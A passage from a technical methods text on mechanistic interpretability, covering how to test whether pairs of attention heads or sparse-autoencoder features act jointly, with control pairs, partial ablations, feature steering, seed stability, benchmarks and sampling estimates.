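With zero ablation, head 3 looks like the feature's main input. With mean ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, and ablating it makes the feature stronger. These are effects of ablating one head at a time, but J is computed from three such differences, so changing the replacement value can alter all three.

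Either result could be misleading. The head may never output zero in normal use. The mean came from the same repeated-token prompts, so if head 3 writes nearly the same vector throughout them, mean ablation leaves its contribution in place. Replacing its output with values from prompts without repetition would help distinguish these explanations. Ablating head 6 reduced a different feature in the same layer by about 30% with both methods, and a reported pair should show this kind of agreement. The experiment covers one layer of one model, so it doesn't show how often the two methods disagree.

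### Matched control pairs

Random pairs are a weak baseline because most components do very little on a given task. Two components with large outputs can have a sizeable J through normalisation alone. Suppose a reported pair has J = 0.20 and random pairs average 0.002 in magnitude. The reported J is a hundred times the random average, but it is ordinary if pairs with outputs of similar size range from 0.12 to 0.25.

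Control pairs should come from the same layers as the reported pair and have similar activation sizes and single effects on the same prompts. Matching layers can matter a great deal. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads from the same layers did almost as much damage as ablating Wang's community. Matching on single effects alone isn't enough for dormant backups, because a backup's single effect is close to zero and most components with near-zero effects are irrelevant.

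A useful design keeps i and replaces j with several components that match it, then keeps j and replaces i. If i has a similar J with every replacement, the effect comes from i in general and not from its relation to j. With m control pairs, of which k have a J at least as large in magnitude as the reported pair's, a simple p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

At least 99 controls are needed to reach 0.01. With five, the smallest possible value is 0.17, however many prompts the researcher uses.

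### Strength as well as presence

An ordinary pair test compares only two states of each component, intact and ablated. The two versions of the toy OR used earlier agree on all four combinations but behave differently in between. This table shows J when the same share of both inputs is removed:

| Share removed | J for x + y − xy | J for 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
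| 75% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Partial ablations show the strength at which a joint effect begins. In the smooth version, J grows gradually, while in the version with a threshold it stays at zero until half of each input is gone. A joint effect that appears only near full strength may be a real threshold, or the intervention may have stopped the network from working normally. Ma and colleagues found that halving the removed feature contributions made the effects closer to additive in eight of nine settings, as the curvature formula predicts for small changes.

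#### The pairwise matrix protocol

*Pairwise matrices for sparse autoencoders* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) proposes a grid of this kind for steering, called the pairwise matrix protocol. One axis is the coefficient, the multiple of a feature's unit direction that the researcher adds to the residual stream at every token. The other is whether the researcher steers one feature or several together. A later version of the paper calls the protocol a steering grid. Its main experiments steer three features together, and "pairwise" refers mostly to the angles between their directions.

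The first of their three findings concerns the steering coefficient. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct is most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Both weakening and strengthening it made disclaimers less common, although strengthening it should have preserved them if the feature simply produced disclaimers. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. The rate fell to 3% at a coefficient of −1,000, 34% at +500 and zero at +1,000. At +500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead.

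Much of that text was repetitive, however. At +500, only 12 of 96 answers had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A feature in Gemma-2-2B-it gave a clearer result. At −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, every answer used a collective "we", and 89% of the text remained intact. A screen of 50 features in the Qwen model found no other example that held up on inspection, so the study doesn't show how common such switches are.

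For the second finding, on joint steering, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three features associated with philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Steering one feature with a coefficient of −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Steering all three with the same coefficient kept the layout of a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes. A strict detector flagged such codes in 7 of 72 answers. As a control, the researchers steered five other sets of three features, matched on angle and on the length of their combined direction. These sets also damaged the text, but none of their 360 answers contained the codes. This is good evidence that the particular features matter, although five control sets is a small sample because the comparison is between sets rather than individual answers.

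#### Matching the size of the push

Steering several features together also moves the residual stream further than steering one. Two perpendicular pushes of length 1 add up to a push of length 1.41. Suppose a model works normally until a push in any direction exceeds length 1.2, and then fails completely. Neither push does damage alone, but together they cause failure, so any two perpendicular directions give J = +1 simply because the combined push is longer.

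The third finding comes from testing this explanation. The combined direction of the three Qwen features is 1.9 units long, so the researchers compared joint steering at −500 with a push of −1,000 along one feature or along a random direction. All three conditions changed the length and angle of the residual stream by similar amounts.

| Intervention | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| Three features together | 7 of 72 |
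| One feature | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |

Distance alone therefore doesn't explain the codes. The contrast with a single feature is less certain, because the 95% intervals overlap slightly and four of the seven flagged answers came from the same recipe prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, joint steering at −10 made 21% of answers to ordinary tasks degenerate, while steering one feature at −10 made none degenerate. When the single feature was pushed as far as the joint steering, the rate was 12.5%, and the intervals overlapped heavily. Most of that apparent joint effect could therefore come from distance.

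The output measure also has to detect damaged text. In one condition, a detector for repeated words and characters flagged no answers as degenerate, even though lexical diversity had fallen to about a third of its normal level. A researcher relying on that detector could mistake damaged text for a coherent joint effect.

### A retrained dictionary

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random seeds learn different features, so a pair found in only one autoencoder may reflect that autoencoder more than the network. To check this, the researcher finds each feature's closest match in a second autoencoder and measures J again for the two matches.

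Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often the effects of single features survive this change. The study used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five autoencoders in each of three settings. It matched features one to one by the directions they write, ablated each feature and its match separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A match passed if

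‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where δ is the change from ablating the original feature and δ′ the change from ablating its match, and the sums run over all the test images.

| Setting | Matches that passed | Features that passed in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 70% | 58% |

None of the matches passed when Li shuffled them among the trained features, or when the second dictionary had random directions. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 matches failed even though both their reading and writing directions had a cosine above 0.7. Two features can write in the same direction while responding to different parts of an image.

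Comparing the features' contributions to the layer, including where and how strongly they are active, predicted the outcome better than comparing their directions. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of 2,560 matches in each setting, while a rule based on directions was wrong for 57 to 86. It also does not require running the later layers, so it is a good first screen for replacements. But one match that passed the screen still failed at the output, even on a new set of images.

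A joint effect needs suitable replacements for both features. If each passed independently at the rates in the table, both would pass in 1%, 17% and 49% of cases. These figures are rough because features with strong joint effects may be more or less stable than average. Even when both features pass the single-feature test, the replacements may not preserve J, because the test allows a difference of up to half the original effect, and that difference may be larger than J.

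A pair that fails this check may still be real, because the second dictionary may split one feature into several. In that case, the researcher should ablate those features together. Li tried replacements built from several features, but they raised the number of passes only slightly.

Evidence from language models is more limited. In the Gemma experiment, ablating the 50 features most associated with repetition lowered copying accuracy by 10, 19 and 12 percentage points with three dictionaries trained from different seeds. The individual features changed between dictionaries, so the group's effect was more stable than its membership. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent features are between training runs, and show that a score of about 0.80 is achievable on their measure, which matches the features of two dictionaries. Li's results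 suggest that researchers should report a comparison of ablations alongside such a score.

### Networks with known interactions

To see how often the search method makes mistakes, a researcher can run the whole procedure, including the choice of cutoff, on a network whose interacting pairs are known, and compare the reported pairs with the true ones. This test can't confirm a pair found in another model. Synthetic functions such as those used by Tsang and colleagues are a convenient source of known interactions. A network trained on such a function may only approximate it, so the researcher should measure J in the network itself instead of assuming that it contains every interaction in the formula.

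InterpBench is a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, intended for testing circuit-finding methods. Its repository includes programs compiled with Tracr. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that separate signals barely interact in most of these programs.

Compiled programs are a weak test for pair finders because so few of their pairs act jointly. Suppose a network has 1,000 pairs, of which two act jointly. A method that reports nothing classifies 99.8% of the pairs correctly, and one lucky discovery raises recall from 0 to 50%. Compiled programs also lack the interference weights that make structural priors less reliable in trained models. A method that reports many false pairs even in compiled programs has a serious problem, but a good result there is little evidence of its recall in a language model.

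InterpBench also contains transformers trained to follow a known circuit, with more realistic weights. These may be a better test if someone first measures how much their components interact. A purpose-built test could include several copies of each kind of relation, such as AND gates, simple backups, groups of three interchangeable components and effects that change sign with the background. It could also force the features to share dimensions. Reporting recall separately for each kind of relation would show which kinds a method misses.

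### Estimating what the shortlist missed

In the earlier example, a shortlist of 10,000 pairs contained 120 joint pairs, and the remaining 990,000 contained another 80. A real search wouldn't reveal the second number. The researcher can estimate it by testing a random sample of unlisted pairs, but joint pairs are so rare that the sample has to be large. The number of tests needed to expect three joint pairs is

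3 × 990,000 / 80 = 37,125

At the speed assumed earlier, this takes about an hour. Each joint pair in the sample represents about 27 among all the unlisted pairs, so finding three gives the correct estimate of 80 missed pairs. The 95% interval is still wide, from about 17 to 234 missed pairs, which means a recall between 34% and 88%. If the sample contains no joint pairs, the researcher can be 95% confident that the shortlist missed no more than about 80.

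A threshold of 0.05 would let through about 1,860 false pairs, far more than the few true ones. A better threshold for the first test is 0.001, which lets through about 37 false pairs. Every pair that passes is then retested on ten times as many fresh prompts. If joint effects average five standard errors, the first test keeps about 96% of them. The retests take less than a minute.

#### Sampling by strata

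Dividing the unlisted pairs into groups, or strata, can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the prior is based on routes from one component to another and therefore misses components that work in parallel. In 80,000 of the 990,000 unlisted pairs, both components are in the same layer, and these pairs include 70 of the 80 missed joint pairs. The researcher doesn't know how many joint pairs were missed or where they are, but has reason to suspect the same-layer pairs and gives them half of the tests.

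| Unlisted pairs | Number | Tests | Joint pairs expected in the sample | Missed pairs represented by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer | 80,000 | 18,562 | 16.2 | 4.3 |
| Different layers | 910,000 | 18,563 | 0.2 | 49 |

The sample now contains about 16 joint pairs instead of three, with the same number of tests. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 45 missed pairs to 27. The researcher has to multiply the number of joint pairs found in each group by the number in the last column, because a raw count would give same-layer pairs too much weight. As long as the researcher samples at random within both groups, the estimate remains unbiased even if the suspicion was wrong, though it may then be less precise than an estimate from a simple random sample.

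### A fair trial of structural priors

Comparing priors directly requires a network small enough that every pair can be tested. GPT-2 small is a good starting point, because testing all 10,296 pairs of its attention heads takes about 17 minutes for each task and kind of ablation. Before looking at the results, the researcher should choose the output measure, the smallest J that counts as joint action, and the formula for each prior. The researcher should then use a second set of prompts to confirm which pairs act jointly.

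Each prior then ranks the same pairs. For shortlists of, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 pairs, the researcher reports recall and precision, the share of the shortlist that acts jointly. Three simple rankings provide the comparison:

- Random order, which would put 9.7% of the joint pairs in a list of 1,000.
- Distance between layers, because a complicated score may mainly reflect depth.
- Single effects, because they take only 144 ablations per prompt and already identify important heads.

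A prior adds information only if it still separates joint pairs from other pairs after matching on layer distance and single effects. The trial should report positive and negative J separately, distinguish pairs where one head feeds the other from pairs whose outputs meet later, and state how much computation each ranking needs. The 10,296 pairs share only 144 heads, so they aren't independent. Repeating the trial on several tasks and models would estimate the uncertainty better than treating every pair as a separate experiment.

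Parts of such a trial already exist. A researcher could run a quick pilot by comparing the weight rankings by Yamagiwa and colleagues with the joint effects that Aghilar and colleagues measured for 45 pairs of IOI heads. The pilot would be too small to show which prior is best. A full trial could then test neurons and features, measuring a random sample of pairs instead of all of them.

### Usefulness as evidence

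Interactions are more credible if they help with a task that wasn't used to find them. Ma and colleagues used their fitted models to pick the best of 128 held-out feature combinations. The picks from models with only single effects fell short of the true best by an average of 2.7% of the output range, compared with 0.5% for models that included pairs. On five harder benchmarks, the pairwise models also picked combinations that gave the correct answer a higher probability. Butler and colleagues' improved pruning of attention heads is similar evidence.

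Such results show that the pair terms contain useful information about the network's behaviour, but they don't show how the interaction works, because different mechanisms can produce the same four measurements. The table below gives two examples. In one, a later component needs separate signals from i and j. In the other, it reads only j, which copies a signal from i.

| Mechanism | Both intact | i ablated | j ablated | Both ablated | i ablated, j held at its intact output |
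|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later AND gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain from i through j | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both mechanisms have J = −1, so a pruning method based on J would treat them the same. They differ only in the last column. A researcher who claims a particular mechanism should therefore predict the result of an intervention like this one before running it.

Steering can also succeed without being specific. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Each feature generally corresponded to at most one of these concepts, and each concept was spread over many features. Yet steering a single feature tended to change several concepts, even though different features acted on separate subspaces. Steering a pair of features may likewise produce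 the intended change along with many others. Measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours would show whether the pair has the specific role its labels suggest.
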